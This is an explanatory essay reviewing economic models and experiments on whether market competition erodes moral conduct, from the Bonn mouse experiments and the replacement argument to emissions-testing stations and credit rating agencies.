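Suppose two doctors share 100 patients, and each patient brings in 40 more than treatment costs. Patients see no difference between the doctors except how freely they prescribe painkillers. If both are strict, each has 50 patients and earns 2,000. If one becomes lenient, she attracts all 100 patients and earns 4,000, but all 100 then get painkillers too freely. She stays strict only if protecting them is worth at least 2,000 to her, or 20 per patient. With ten strict doctors, each has 10 patients. One who became lenient would gain another 90 and earn 3,600 more, so she stays strict only if protecting patients is worth at least 36 per patient to her.

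Now suppose the other doctors are already lenient. A doctor who becomes strict loses all her patients, and they all get the painkillers elsewhere. The replacement argument, "if I do not do it, someone else will", is true in her case because her refusal does not change whether patients get the painkillers. The argument is false when all the other doctors are strict, since her leniency alone would cause the harm. Doctors with identical values can therefore end up either all strict or all lenient, and Dewatripont and Tirole suggest that this may be why moral norms differ between otherwise similar markets.

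The replacement argument is usually only partly true. Patients may prefer a doctor who is nearby or whom they know, and some would rather go without the drug than switch. If 60 of every 100 patients whom a doctor refuses get the drug elsewhere, her refusal still protects 40. The argument also has no force for someone who asks what would happen if everyone acted as she did. Dewatripont and Tirole show that suppliers who reason this way behave as well as possible, no matter how intense the competition is.

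Flexible fees give a strict doctor another way to keep her patients. If they would pay 15 extra for leniency, she can charge 15 less than the lenient doctors. She will do so if her moral weight is more than 15 a patient, whether she has one rival or nine, provided the lower fee still covers her costs. More rivals make leniency more effective at attracting patients, but they also drive down fees, so each patient brings in less profit. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, these two effects cancel exactly.

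When prices are fixed, competition can also improve conduct if customers want firms to behave well. Schools that receive the same voucher for every pupil have to compete on how they treat pupils, and parents who care about this will choose the better ones. Where patients want leniency, a lower fixed fee makes doctors stricter, because a doctor loses less income by turning a patient away, and loses nothing if the fee only just covers her costs.

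### What buyers express and what they can see

Ponthière and Stevens also question whether purchases reveal everything buyers care about. A shopper may feel less guilty when many others share the blame, or may come to accept a practice because everyone around her buys the product. They cite a survey in which some Germans were concerned about farm animals but unwilling to pay more for better treatment. They acknowledge that laboratory evidence that markets weaken moral concern is disputed.

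They represent this by assuming that buyers express only a fraction of their moral valuation when they shop. If the fraction is 0.6, the ethical factory chooses *a* = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 instead of 1.5. A monopolist would also choose 1.1, so the irrelevance result still holds, but at a lower level of conduct. This criticism therefore concerns the reliance on purchases to express moral preferences, and would apply even to a market with one seller. It could help explain why Californians voted to ban cages but kept buying eggs from caged hens.

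In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) challenge a different assumption, that buyers can see what each firm does. They suppose that buyers know only an industry's average conduct. They point to scandals such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions, which also damaged the reputation of other firms in the industry. If one of ten factories adds a point of cleaning, the average rises by a tenth of a point. Buyers then pay only 0.1 more, and they pay it to all ten factories.

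The owner's own moral weight is unaffected, so with *n* factories he chooses *a* = 1/*n* + 0.5.

| Number of factories | Ethical owner | Profit-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Very many | about 0.5 | about 0 |

Here competition does worsen conduct, because each factory pays the full cost of its own cleaning but shares the reward with its rivals. The ethical owner is also more at risk of being driven out. With ten factories, he spends 0.18 a unit on cleaning, while a profit-seeker spends 0.005. Buyers can't tell them apart and pay both the same price, so he is 0.175 a unit worse off, compared with 0.125 when buyers could see the difference.

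Competition in this model means the number of firms. If the same ten factories competed harder on price, their cleaning would not change unless some could no longer break even. A cartel does not solve the problem, because buyers still see only the industry average. Baland and Ferroni find that common ownership does help, because an investor with shares in all ten factories gains when the whole industry's reputation improves. If buyers want something harmful, the effect of adding firms reverses. Conduct then improves as the number of firms grows, because a firm that misbehaves gets only a small part of the reward.

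Dewatripont and Tirole had already allowed for poorly informed buyers, and their result still held. They assumed a fixed chance that buyers would find out what a firm had done, perhaps through a scandal in the press. If that chance is one in five, the ethical factory chooses 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, however many rivals it has. The disagreement is therefore about whether buyers know less about each firm when there are more firms. That seems likely for hundreds of small workshops supplying the same shops, and less likely for a few famous brands. Baland and Ferroni note that eco-labels and fair-trade labels are one remedy, because a reliable label lets buyers reward a firm for its own conduct.

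## Do people act less morally in markets than on their own?

To find out whether markets change how people behave, researchers have to compare similar people making the same moral choice inside and outside a market. Real trades seldom allow this comparison because people choose which trades to enter, and those with moral objections may stay away. Economists have therefore set up small laboratory markets in which every trade harms someone who takes no part in it. They randomly assign volunteers to trade or to decide alone.

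### Ten euros or a mouse

The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran the best known of these experiments, published in 2013 as *Morals and Markets*. They showed volunteers in Bonn a video of mice suffocating in gas. Some volunteers then chose, alone and only once, between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, and a mouse was killed if they agreed.

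In an experiment where participants could take money or spare a mouse's life, 46.0 percent of those who decided alone took €10, while 72.2 percent of sellers in a market accepted €10 or less. These figures come from *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020), which later re-examined the result. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, and the experimenters bought every mouse that a participant spared.

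*Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn press release, gives Falk and Szech's explanations for why people act less morally in markets: traders concentrate on profit and competition, share the guilt with a partner, and see other people breaking the same moral rule. For goods with no moral significance, people made similar choices alone and in the market, which helps rule out the possibility that they simply ask for less money whenever they bargain.

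Falk and Szech also ran a market with many buyers and sellers. The price of a mouse's life fell there, which they took as further evidence that markets erode morals. But *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2020) showing that prices can fall without this erosion. If ten sellers face five buyers, for instance, the buyers only have to pay enough to attract the five sellers who care least about mice. The price can be very low even if all ten value a mouse's life as much as they did before.

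Other economists soon disputed the main result as well. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2014) called the claim unfounded and argued that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way. The design also had a simpler problem, which was that people deciding alone made one choice while the pairs bargained for ten rounds.

### The market or the ten rounds?

Bartling and colleagues separated the two differences by testing all four combinations of setting (alone or in a market) and number of rounds (one or ten). The volunteers, students in Zurich, could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity that pays for surgery on leprosy patients in India.

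In the market, two people bargained over how to split the 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the donation. Outside the market, one person considered every possible split with a silent partner and said which she would accept. The sum of money, the number of people and the range of options were therefore the same in both settings, unlike in Bonn. Taking the money was also a moral matter to these students. Of 62 others the researchers asked, 61 thought most people would call it socially inappropriate.

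The table shows the share of people willing to cancel the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Two-person market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Falk and Szech compared one round alone with ten rounds in a market. Bartling and colleagues repeated this comparison in Zurich and closely reproduced the original gap, with 41.2 percent alone and 74.5 percent in the market. But the gap almost disappears when the number of rounds is equal. The market adds 0.6 percentage points with one round and 5.1 with ten, and the 5.1-point difference is well within what chance could produce. Going from one round to ten adds 28 points even for people who never enter a market.

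The original experiment did not include people who decided alone ten times, so nobody can make this comparison with the Bonn data. Bartling and colleagues still think their result strongly suggests that repetition was the cause there too.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the researchers counted sellers. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price he accepted or asked for in any of the ten rounds, and the middle column of the table follows their method. A seller who insists on 12 francs in nine rounds but accepts 9 in the other counts as willing to accept 10 or less. Someone who plays ten rounds therefore has ten chances to be counted this way instead of one.

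A person's median price, the middle of their ten prices, is less sensitive to a single lapse. By that measure, the difference between market and non-market disappears, and the effect of repetition on people deciding alone shrinks from 28 points to 16. Chance still wouldn't easily explain an effect of that size. But the share accepting 10 francs or less stayed roughly level from the first round to the last, so people didn't become steadily more selfish.

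About 40 percent of those who decided alone ten times named the same price every time, and 41.5 percent of this group accepted 10 francs or less, almost the same share as in the one-round version. Among the rest, whose price varied, 89.5 percent accepted 10 francs or less at least once, but only 42.1 percent did so every time. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another, though they do not consider their analysis conclusive. If so, deciding ten times made people less consistent without changing what they thought was right.

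The comparison could hide a real effect of markets, because a person deciding alone reveals the smallest sum she would accept, while a trader reveals only what he asked for or got. If he would have settled for 8 francs and his partner offered him 12, he appears more scrupulous than he is. Bartling and colleagues therefore also counted everyone who accepted any sum up to the full 20 francs. In the one-round version this was 61.8 percent of people alone and 56.1 percent in the market, so again people did not behave worse in the market. But with only about a hundred people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten points.

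Bartling and colleagues do not claim that markets are harmless in general. Their market consisted of two people, and either could save the donation by refusing to deal, with no risk that a rival would make the deal instead.

### When refusing changes nothing

In 2016, when British MPs debated whether to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson told them that other Western countries would soon take over the trade if Britain stopped selling. This replacement argument depends on whether a person is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the harm occurs.

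Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, quote Johnson's remark and test the argument without a market. They put volunteers into groups of eight and assigned each group eight mice. Everyone chose privately between €10 and nothing. If at least one member took the money, all eight mice died, and those who had refused still got nothing. The researchers compared these groups with people who each decided alone about one mouse.

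A member who refuses saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. Suppose each of them refuses with a probability of 54 percent, the rate among people deciding alone in the 2013 experiment. The chance that all seven do so is

0.54⁷ ≈ 0.013

or a little over 1 percent. Refusing then saves an average of 8 × 0.013, or about 0.11 mice. Someone deciding alone gives up €10 to save one mouse, while a group member in effect pays about €93 per mouse. A person could value mice equally in both settings and still refuse only in the first. This is an example of the incentive channel.

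People in groups took the money significantly more often, and no mouse survived in any group. Those who thought their own choice was less likely to decide the outcome were also more likely to take it. Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a children's cancer charity. Outsiders who only read the instructions made similar predictions about what others would do, so the participants were probably not inventing a low opinion of their group to excuse themselves.

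Repetition had a different effect here than in Zurich. People who made the charity choice alone a second time were, on average, as generous as before, while those in groups became more selfish. In another version, group members chose one after another and could see earlier choices. Once someone had taken the money, the donation was lost, so later members could refuse the money only on principle, and almost none did.

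Ziegler and colleagues studied this situation in a market. Five buyers and five sellers traded over several rounds, and each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades in each round earned the buyer and seller up to €3.80 together, but the profit fell to €0.20 by the last trades. In a practice round before any trade did harm, every group made every possible trade.

The researchers then varied how much each person could trade.

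| Limit on each trader | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 units | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 of 15 units | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit (15 of 15 units) | 99% | 83% |

When each trader may make only a limited number of trades, a trader who holds back prevents some trades because nobody else may use her share, but without a limit, others can make the trades she refuses. The last three trades in a round canceled a total of €4.50 in donations and earned the traders €0.60. Only 9 percent of the people from the unlimited market would cancel a first donation for €0.20 when they decided alone.

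Every version had ten traders, and the second and third also offered the same profits. So the collapse came from each trader being able to take over what another refused, not from having more competitors.

The trading in the unlimited market has two possible explanations. A few people who cared little about vaccines might have made all the late trades while everyone else abstained, or people who did care might have traded because they thought others would do so anyway. Ziegler and colleagues tested the first explanation by forming groups only of people with middling moral preferences and telling participants that the groups were formed this way. These groups still made 99.8 percent of the possible trades. In the original unlimited market, 72 percent of the more scrupulous half tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 94 percent of the less scrupulous half.

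To test the second explanation, they told some traders about an earlier session in which, on average, 8.5 people had tried to make a particular late trade, and told others about one in which nobody had. Traders given the high figure expected about seven of the other nine to try, while those given the low figure expected fewer than four. Among traders who moved first, 70 percent of those given the high figure tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of those given the low one. Because the researchers decided who saw which figure, the difference is good evidence that expecting to be replaced makes people more likely to trade.

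This is close to a laboratory case of competition overriding a moral preference. Before trading, people required an average of €1.42 to cancel a €1.50 donation, so most of them cared enough about the vaccines to give something up for them. After the market, they still rated such trades as inappropriate. One participant wrote, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow." Ziegler and colleagues expect that traders would support limits on trading, but did not hold a vote. Traders might have voted to keep the earliest trades, which earned the partners more than the donation was worth.

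The experiment also reopened the dispute over markets in which everyone is pivotal. Ziegler and colleagues compared their one-unit market with people who made the decision alone the same number of times. In the first round, 62 percent of traders and 49 percent of people alone cancelled a donation for its value or less, a gap that could be due to chance. Over four rounds, 89 percent of traders did so at least once, against 59 percent of people alone. They conclude that even these markets partly erode morals. But they had not registered this comparison in advance, and counting people who lapsed at least once is open to the same objection as using the lowest price in Zurich. The evidence for harm is much firmer in markets where traders can replace one another.

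Participants also made donation decisions on their own before and after the market. In the two markets where people could trade several units, the value they placed on a donation fell by about 20 cents, roughly a seventh. This is some evidence for the value-change channel, though the researchers measured the fall only minutes after the market. The fall was about the same with and without a limit on trading, so the replacement argument does not explain it.

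People from these two markets also came to underestimate how much others cared about the donation. They had seen a lot of selfish trading and apparently took it as a sign of what other traders wanted. Outside the laboratory, people who underestimate how many others share their moral preference might not bother to campaign for a binding rule.

Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will end the opioid crisis, since other suppliers can take its place. They also prefer limits on each trader to limits on the total. If a government caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits, for example, a firm that pollutes less out of conscience only frees a permit for someone else.

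### Can a social norm block the excuse?

The replacement argument doesn't persuade everyone. Someone who believes that killing a mouse is wrong in itself has no reason to kill one just because it will die anyway. A widely shared norm might also make the argument harder to use as an excuse.

*The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) uses a series of experiments to test whether people excuse a selfish act on the grounds that someone else could do it instead. The results are consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the use of this excuse. A 2017 version of the paper states more strongly that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act. It also reports that where no norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

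This is hard to reconcile with the unlimited vaccine market, where people traded frantically in violation of a norm they acknowledged. That norm may have been weaker than the one in the leprosy experiment. Of the 1,022 people whom Ziegler and colleagues asked, 841 (82 percent) rated it inappropriate to take €1 for oneself in place of a €1.50 donation, whereas condemnation of taking the money in the leprosy experiment was nearly unanimous. The participants also judged cancelling a donation less harshly when it happened in a market. Perhaps the excuse fails only when almost everyone shares the norm and applies it to trading as well, but none of these experiments tested this by varying the strength of a norm.

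People can also use the excuse without believing it. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer who helped hide the energy company Enron's losses, later said that if he had refused, the company would have "just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues quote him as an example of the replacement argument in corporate crime.

The excuse that someone else would consume a good anyway may weaken the norm against consuming it, as well as change people's estimate of what refusing would achieve. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which people weighed money for themselves against carbon emissions. Some could reason that another person would consume the good if they did not, and others that refusing it might waste resources. The experiment found that these excuses changed people's beliefs about how common selfish behaviour was and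 how acceptable others found it, and reduced the moral cost of consuming.

Holzmann (2026), in a doctoral dissertation, reports another experiment in which replacement increased total harm. The increase seems to have come from other participants stepping in, rather than from people behaving worse because they expected to be replaced. In the vaccine market, by contrast, changing people's expectations changed what they did.

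Holzmann's participants then voted on a binding rule, a carbon price. Support among those who had experienced replacement was five percentage points lower than among the others when the revenue was to go into the general state budget, and no lower under two other uses of the money. If competition had overridden their moral preferences, one might expect their support to have been higher. Voters' views of a rule evidently depend on who gets the money as well as on the harm it prevents.

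### Forty-five experiments at once

Each of these results depends on choices the researchers made about the harm, the money and the rules of the game. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, measured how much such choices matter. They invited research teams to take part, and asked each team to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one group that competed and one that didn't. They received 95 designs, chose 50 at random and ran the 45 that the teams completed. They randomly assigned each of the 18,123 participants to one design.

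In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores for £0.10 per correct answer. Those in the competition group got another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a rival, which gave them more reason to cheat. In a second design, 25 people competed at a computer task for a £10 prize, and each then decided how much of a separate £0.50 to give to charity. In a third, the winners received only symbolic medals, and everyone could then raise or lower other group members' earnings.

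Huber and colleagues found that competition worsened behaviour by an average of 0.086 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a random person from the group without competition would behave better than a random person from the competing group about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. The gap in the mouse experiment converts to about 0.6 standard deviations.

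The average is probably not zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.144 to −0.027. But it depends somewhat on which designs are included. In four designs, people may have dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and without those designs the size of the effect falls to 0.066. The teams had also rated the quality of one another's designs in advance, and the better-rated half alone showed no clear effect.

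The differences between designs were larger than the average effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies across designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, after allowing for chance differences between the people in each. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about 30 percent of reasonable designs, however many people took part. Of the 45 designs tested, seven showed at least suggestive evidence of harm, two showed at least suggestive evidence of a benefit, and the rest showed nothing clear. A single experiment, including the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

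In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly could help a person win, as in the puzzle task. In the other 19, people competed first and then made a moral choice that had no bearing on the contest. A larger effect in the first group would point to incentives, while a clear effect in the second would suggest that competing changes people's attitudes. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence of a difference between the groups, but they had too few designs to detect a modest one. Whether bad behavior could help a person win, the type of moral choice, and whether there was a cash prize together explained only about 6 percent of the variation between designs.

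Huber and colleagues warn that their participants were English speakers from one online platform, competing against strangers, and that results might differ in a laboratory or in the field. The sums were also small. A person who gives up a £0.70 bonus to stay honest has not risked a job or a business. Larger sums would increase the temptation, but in real firms the harm to victims and the damage to a cheat's reputation are often larger too, so small stakes could bias the result in either direction. A few minutes of competition also gives people little time to change their moral beliefs. No participant can go bankrupt, so none of these experiments can show whether competition drives people who behave well out of the market.

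## Do people in market societies hold weaker moral values?

Markets may take years or generations to change what people believe is right, so researchers have compared people who live with different amounts of trade. Most have found that people with more experience of markets treat strangers better. But these people also tend to differ in religion, law, schooling and family life, any of which could explain the result.

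### Sharing a day's wage

The best-known comparison is *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010). People in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to townspeople in Missouri, played three games for real money. In the dictator game, one player received about a day's local wage and decided how much to give to an anonymous partner. In the ultimatum game, the partner could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the third game, an onlooker could pay to punish a player who offered too little.

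The researchers measured market integration as the share of people's calories that they bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People who bought more of their food made fairer offers. A community that bought 20 percentage points more of its food offered roughly 2 to 3.4 percentage points more of the money. If the relation is a straight line, people who buy all their food would offer roughly 10 to 17 points more than people who buy none. Members of world religions also made fairer offers in some of the games.

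The sample has only fifteen populations, and fairness may have encouraged trade rather than trade encouraging fairness. The games also involved cash and an anonymous partner, a situation much more familiar to a shopkeeper than to a forager. A forager who keeps most of the cash in a game may still share meat with the whole camp.

### The folktales of 943 societies

In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke studied folktales instead of games. Using a catalogue covering 943 pre-industrial societies, he counted how many of 30 concepts related to trade and money appeared in each society's tales. He compared this count with four moral measures: how often the tales mentioned helping and sharing as opposed to selfishness; how often they mentioned trust; how often they mentioned guilt, shame and anger; and how far they favoured universal values such as justice over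 group values such as family and obedience.

Societies whose tales mentioned trade and money more scored higher on all four measures. A rise of one standard deviation in the market score went with a rise of 0.29 standard deviations in helping and sharing, 0.40 in universal values, 0.41 in trust and 0.44 in moral emotions. The relation also held between societies less than 100 kilometres apart, which usually share much of their climate and culture. General modernisation does not seem to explain it, because tales with more mentions of schools, or of legal and political institutions, emphasised universal values less.

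To separate cause from correlation, Enke looked for reasons to trade that had nothing to do with morals. A society near an ancient trade route, or in a region with several kinds of vegetation and so more varied goods to exchange, was more likely to trade, regardless of what its people believed. Enke used these two geographic facts to predict each society's market score. The predicted score was correlated with moral language, and the estimates were mostly larger than before. For universal values, they rose from about 0.4 to between 1.3 and 1.8.

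Such a large increase could mean that the folktales are a noisy measure of trade, which would have made the first estimates too low. It could also mean that trade routes changed morals through something other than trade, such as religion. Merchants and pilgrims carried religions along these routes, and Enke took his trade-route measure from a study of the spread of Islam. But he got similar results when he used only the variety of vegetation, so religion is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

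A more basic weakness is that word counts don't capture what the tales mean. Enke acknowledges that a story can mention helping others in order to mock the idea. A society might also tell more stories about fairness because its traders cheat so often.

### Who cheats whom in Greenland

Neighbours in the same village live under the same laws and local government, so comparing them removes many of the differences between societies. In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) made this comparison with 543 people in 13 Greenlandic towns and settlements, where some residents live by hunting and fishing while others buy their food and work for wages. Agneman's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (2020), includes an earlier version of the study with detailed figures.

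Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number, receiving 10 kroner (about $1.50) for a one, 20 for a two, and so on up to 60 for a six. Nobody could identify a liar, but if everyone told the truth, the average payment would be close to 35 kroner. Any part of the 60 kroner that a participant did not claim went to someone else in the study. The researchers randomly chose whether to say nothing about this, to say that the money would go to another participant, or to say that it would go to someone from the same village.

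Cheating was common, but participants did not cheat people from their own village. They claimed an average of 39.0 kroner when they heard nothing about the other person, 38.7 when they knew only that another participant would lose, and 35.1 when they knew the loser came from their village. The next table shows how much less they claimed in the last case.

| Group | Change in the amount claimed |
|---|---|
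| At least half of diet hunted, fished, gathered or shared | −6.9 kroner |
| Most of diet bought | −1.1 kroner |
| Works in fishing, hunting or boating | −10.5 kroner |
| Works in another job | −0.8 kroner |

People in the traditional economy did nearly all the cheating, but they stopped when it would hurt a neighbour. People in the market economy claimed close to the honest amount no matter who would lose out. Agneman found that the traditional group was also more religious, had closer family networks, had less experience of Danish institutions and used the internet less. Controlling for these differences did not weaken the result.

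People may still have chosen their way of life to suit their morals. Someone who distrusts outsiders might prefer hunting to working in a shop. Agneman therefore looked only at people who still lived where they were born and had fewer options. The estimates were about as large, but the one using the diet-based measure was no longer statistically significant. He also predicted people's way of life from the size of their birthplace and from how many of their parents came from small settlements. These estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive, and growing up in a small place could itself make people loyal to their neighbours.

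The study is better evidence about dealing with strangers than about competition. Agneman counted people in education, health care and the public sector as part of the market economy because they depend on outsiders, but few of them compete for customers. The other measures, bought food and stories about money, show that people trade, but not how hard sellers have to compete for business.

### A tournament for typists

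Chen and Reinhart (2024), in *Markets and morality*, varied competition directly, though only for about half an hour. In May 2009 they hired 180 online workers, mostly American and Indian, to copy passages from a Tagalog translation of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Tagalog was not their native language. Everyone copied three paragraphs at 10 cents a paragraph. For the next three, half the workers, chosen at random, kept the same rate. The others competed in groups of three, where the most accurate typist received 30 cents a paragraph and the other two got nothing.

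Some workers then considered whether it was permissible to push a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing him to save five others. Among workers on the fixed rate, 23 of 49 approved, compared with 6 of 44 who had competed. The rest considered diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and 83 percent of both groups approved.

Chen and Reinhart conclude that competition made workers more committed to moral rules and less inclined to judge an act by its results. Among workers who considered the footbridge dilemma, 14 percent of those who competed approved of pushing the man, compared with 47 percent of those paid a fixed rate. This does not mean that competition made their values stronger or weaker, because people with serious moral convictions give both answers. Competition also may not have caused most of the gap. Another 89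 workers copied a single paragraph and answered immediately, and between 21 and 25 percent of those who considered the dilemma approved of pushing the man, which is closer to the competitors' rate than to that of the fixed-rate workers.

All 180 workers could also give 10 cents to the Red Cross or Red Crescent. Of those on the fixed rate, 51 percent donated, compared with 41 percent of the competitors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the competitors, 54 percent of the eventual winners and 32 percent of the eventual losers donated, before anyone knew who had won. Chen and Reinhart suggest that competing made accurate typists more generous. But their figures imply that about 58 percent of equally accurate typists on the fixed rate donated, so the tournament's only effect may have been to make less accurate typists less generous.

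Chen and Reinhart also report that the effect of competition on moral judgement reversed in richer countries. However, one of their main estimates suggests that it only faded, reaching zero at a national income of about $70,000 a person, well above the American level at the time. They acknowledge that such a short experiment mainly brings ideas to mind briefly and cannot show whether the effect lasts.

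### Strangers and kin

Markets could widen people's concern for strangers while loosening their duties to relatives and neighbours. Enke's measure of universal values can't show whether both happen, because a society's score rises if its tales mention justice more often or family less often.

The Greenland experiment tests this more directly. When a fellow villager would lose money as a result, people in the market economy claimed about 2 kroner more than people in the traditional economy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Honesty towards neighbours therefore seems to have survived, but villagers also have other obligations to each other, such as sharing food. Greenlandic hunters traditionally divide large catches according to community rules, while a wage-earner who would never cheat a neighbour may not expect to share groceries with him.

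Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), a blog post that collects favourable studies of markets, cites an experiment in which the sociologist Delia Baldassarri left letters in public places across Italy to see whether people would post them. Where people were more helpful towards their own group, they were also more helpful towards outsiders. This is evidence against a trade-off between the two, though posting a stranger's letter is a very small favour compared with caring for an elderly parent.

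Trading with outsiders could also change how people see them as a group. Earlier research had found that people tend to extend moral concern to outsiders after good contact and withhold it after bad contact. Trade could have either effect, depending on whether the traders felt they had gained or been cheated. *The humanizing effect of market interaction* (Harris, Myers and Kaiser, 2023) measured how often, how favourably and in what moral terms people spoke of an outside group, and found that trade had a humanising effect. How people speak of outsiders is weaker evidence than how they treat them, however, because a seller has a commercial reason to speak well of his customers.

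Henrich concludes in the essay *Do Markets Make Us Fair, Trusting, and Cooperative* that admirers and critics of markets are both partly right. Whether looser ties to kin are a moral loss depends on the duty in question. For example, an official who refuses to give his cousin a job disappoints his family but treats the other applicants fairly.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that trade generally destroys concern for strangers. They use different kinds of evidence and mostly do not share the same weaknesses. Religion could explain part of the pattern across societies, but it is a less convincing explanation for differences within Greenlandic villages. The studies cannot show whether more intense competition would change the values of people who already buy nearly everything they use. The critics of commerce worried mostly about such people, and we can learn little about them from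 comparing hunters with wage-earners.

### From people's values to firms' conduct

Even if markets improve people's values, firms may not behave any better. A Greenlander who reports a die roll honestly gives up at most 50 kroner. No rival can use her honesty to take her customers, and nobody else can claim the money she gives up. A factory owner who pays for a safeguard may lose both customers and profit to a rival who doesn't. Most traders in the unlimited vaccine market cared about the donations but still cancelled almost all of them.

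A market can also depend on its least scrupulous member. Suppose 90 percent of people would never run a factory without a safeguard, and 20 people chosen at random own the factories. The chance that at least one of them would drop the safeguard is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88 percent. If better values raised the share who would refuse to 95 percent, there would be half as many unscrupulous people, but the chance would only fall to 64 percent. If buyers ignore the safeguard, one such owner can be enough to start a race to the bottom. The real chance may be higher, because owners are not a random sample. People who don't mind the harm have more reason to enter a trade in which it pays.

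When people come to care about more strangers, competition may have more moral preferences to override, as it may when incomes rise. People who come to care about a factory's neighbours, for example, may still be unable to protect them without a binding rule.

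## Do real firms break more rules when they face more rivals?

To test whether competition makes firms break rules, researchers have to compare places with different numbers of rivals and observe conduct that firms try to hide. In several industries where researchers have done this, firms facing more competition broke or bent the rules more often. But nobody assigned the rivals at random, and places with many competitors usually differ in other ways that could also explain the pattern.

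### Inspectors paid by those they inspect

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to test cars' emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests that 11,423 stations carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations, like the doctors with fixed fees, cannot attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. A regular customer is worth far more than the test fee. A year's service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200, and typically about half of that is gross profit.

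Stations passed 93 percent of cars. Bennett and colleagues found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after allowing for neighbourhood and the car's mileage, age and model. That is roughly one more pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The average station had 1.6 rivals that close, and these rivals account for about 39,000 extra passes over the four years, or 0.14 percent of all tests.

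The pattern looks like cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that take some driving to restore. The test allows cars built before 2001 to have two unset indicators and newer cars only one, so older cars are easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of newer cars. Rivals made no clear difference to the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less often.

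Another comparison, with 442 stations that test only fleets, such as police cars, is harder to interpret. These stations do not compete for customers, yet the published estimates imply that their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each additional station nearby, a much larger change than at ordinary stations. Areas with many stations may therefore differ in ways that the researchers could not control for. If cars there are in worse condition, the true effect of rivalry is larger than the estimate.

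Bennett and colleagues also conclude that new stations lead the decline in standards. Each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate about four times as much as an established one's. But with no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established one's. By these figures, a new station would need more than four nearby rivals to become the more lenient, and the average number was 1.6. About 40 percent of new stations stopped testing within a year, which gives them a strong reason to please drivers, though the study does not compare the survival of strict and lenient stations.

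Rivalry probably explains only part of the cheating. Earlier studies, based on an older kind of test, estimated that stations passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. But a station with no rival within two blocks may have several within a mile, so the study probably understates the effect of competition.

Credit rating agencies are also inspectors of a kind. They judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and that company pays their fee. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than one in ten in 1997 to about one in three by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded.

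As Fitch's share grew, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse guides to bond yields and defaults. Agencies classify companies as investment grade, which is safer, or speculative, which is riskier. In one version of the analysis, speculative companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

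Companies' accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which makes it less likely that defaults there were simply harder to predict. However, later research that controlled for unobserved differences between industries found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Whether competition inflated ratings is therefore disputed, but the finding about defaults rests on separate tests.

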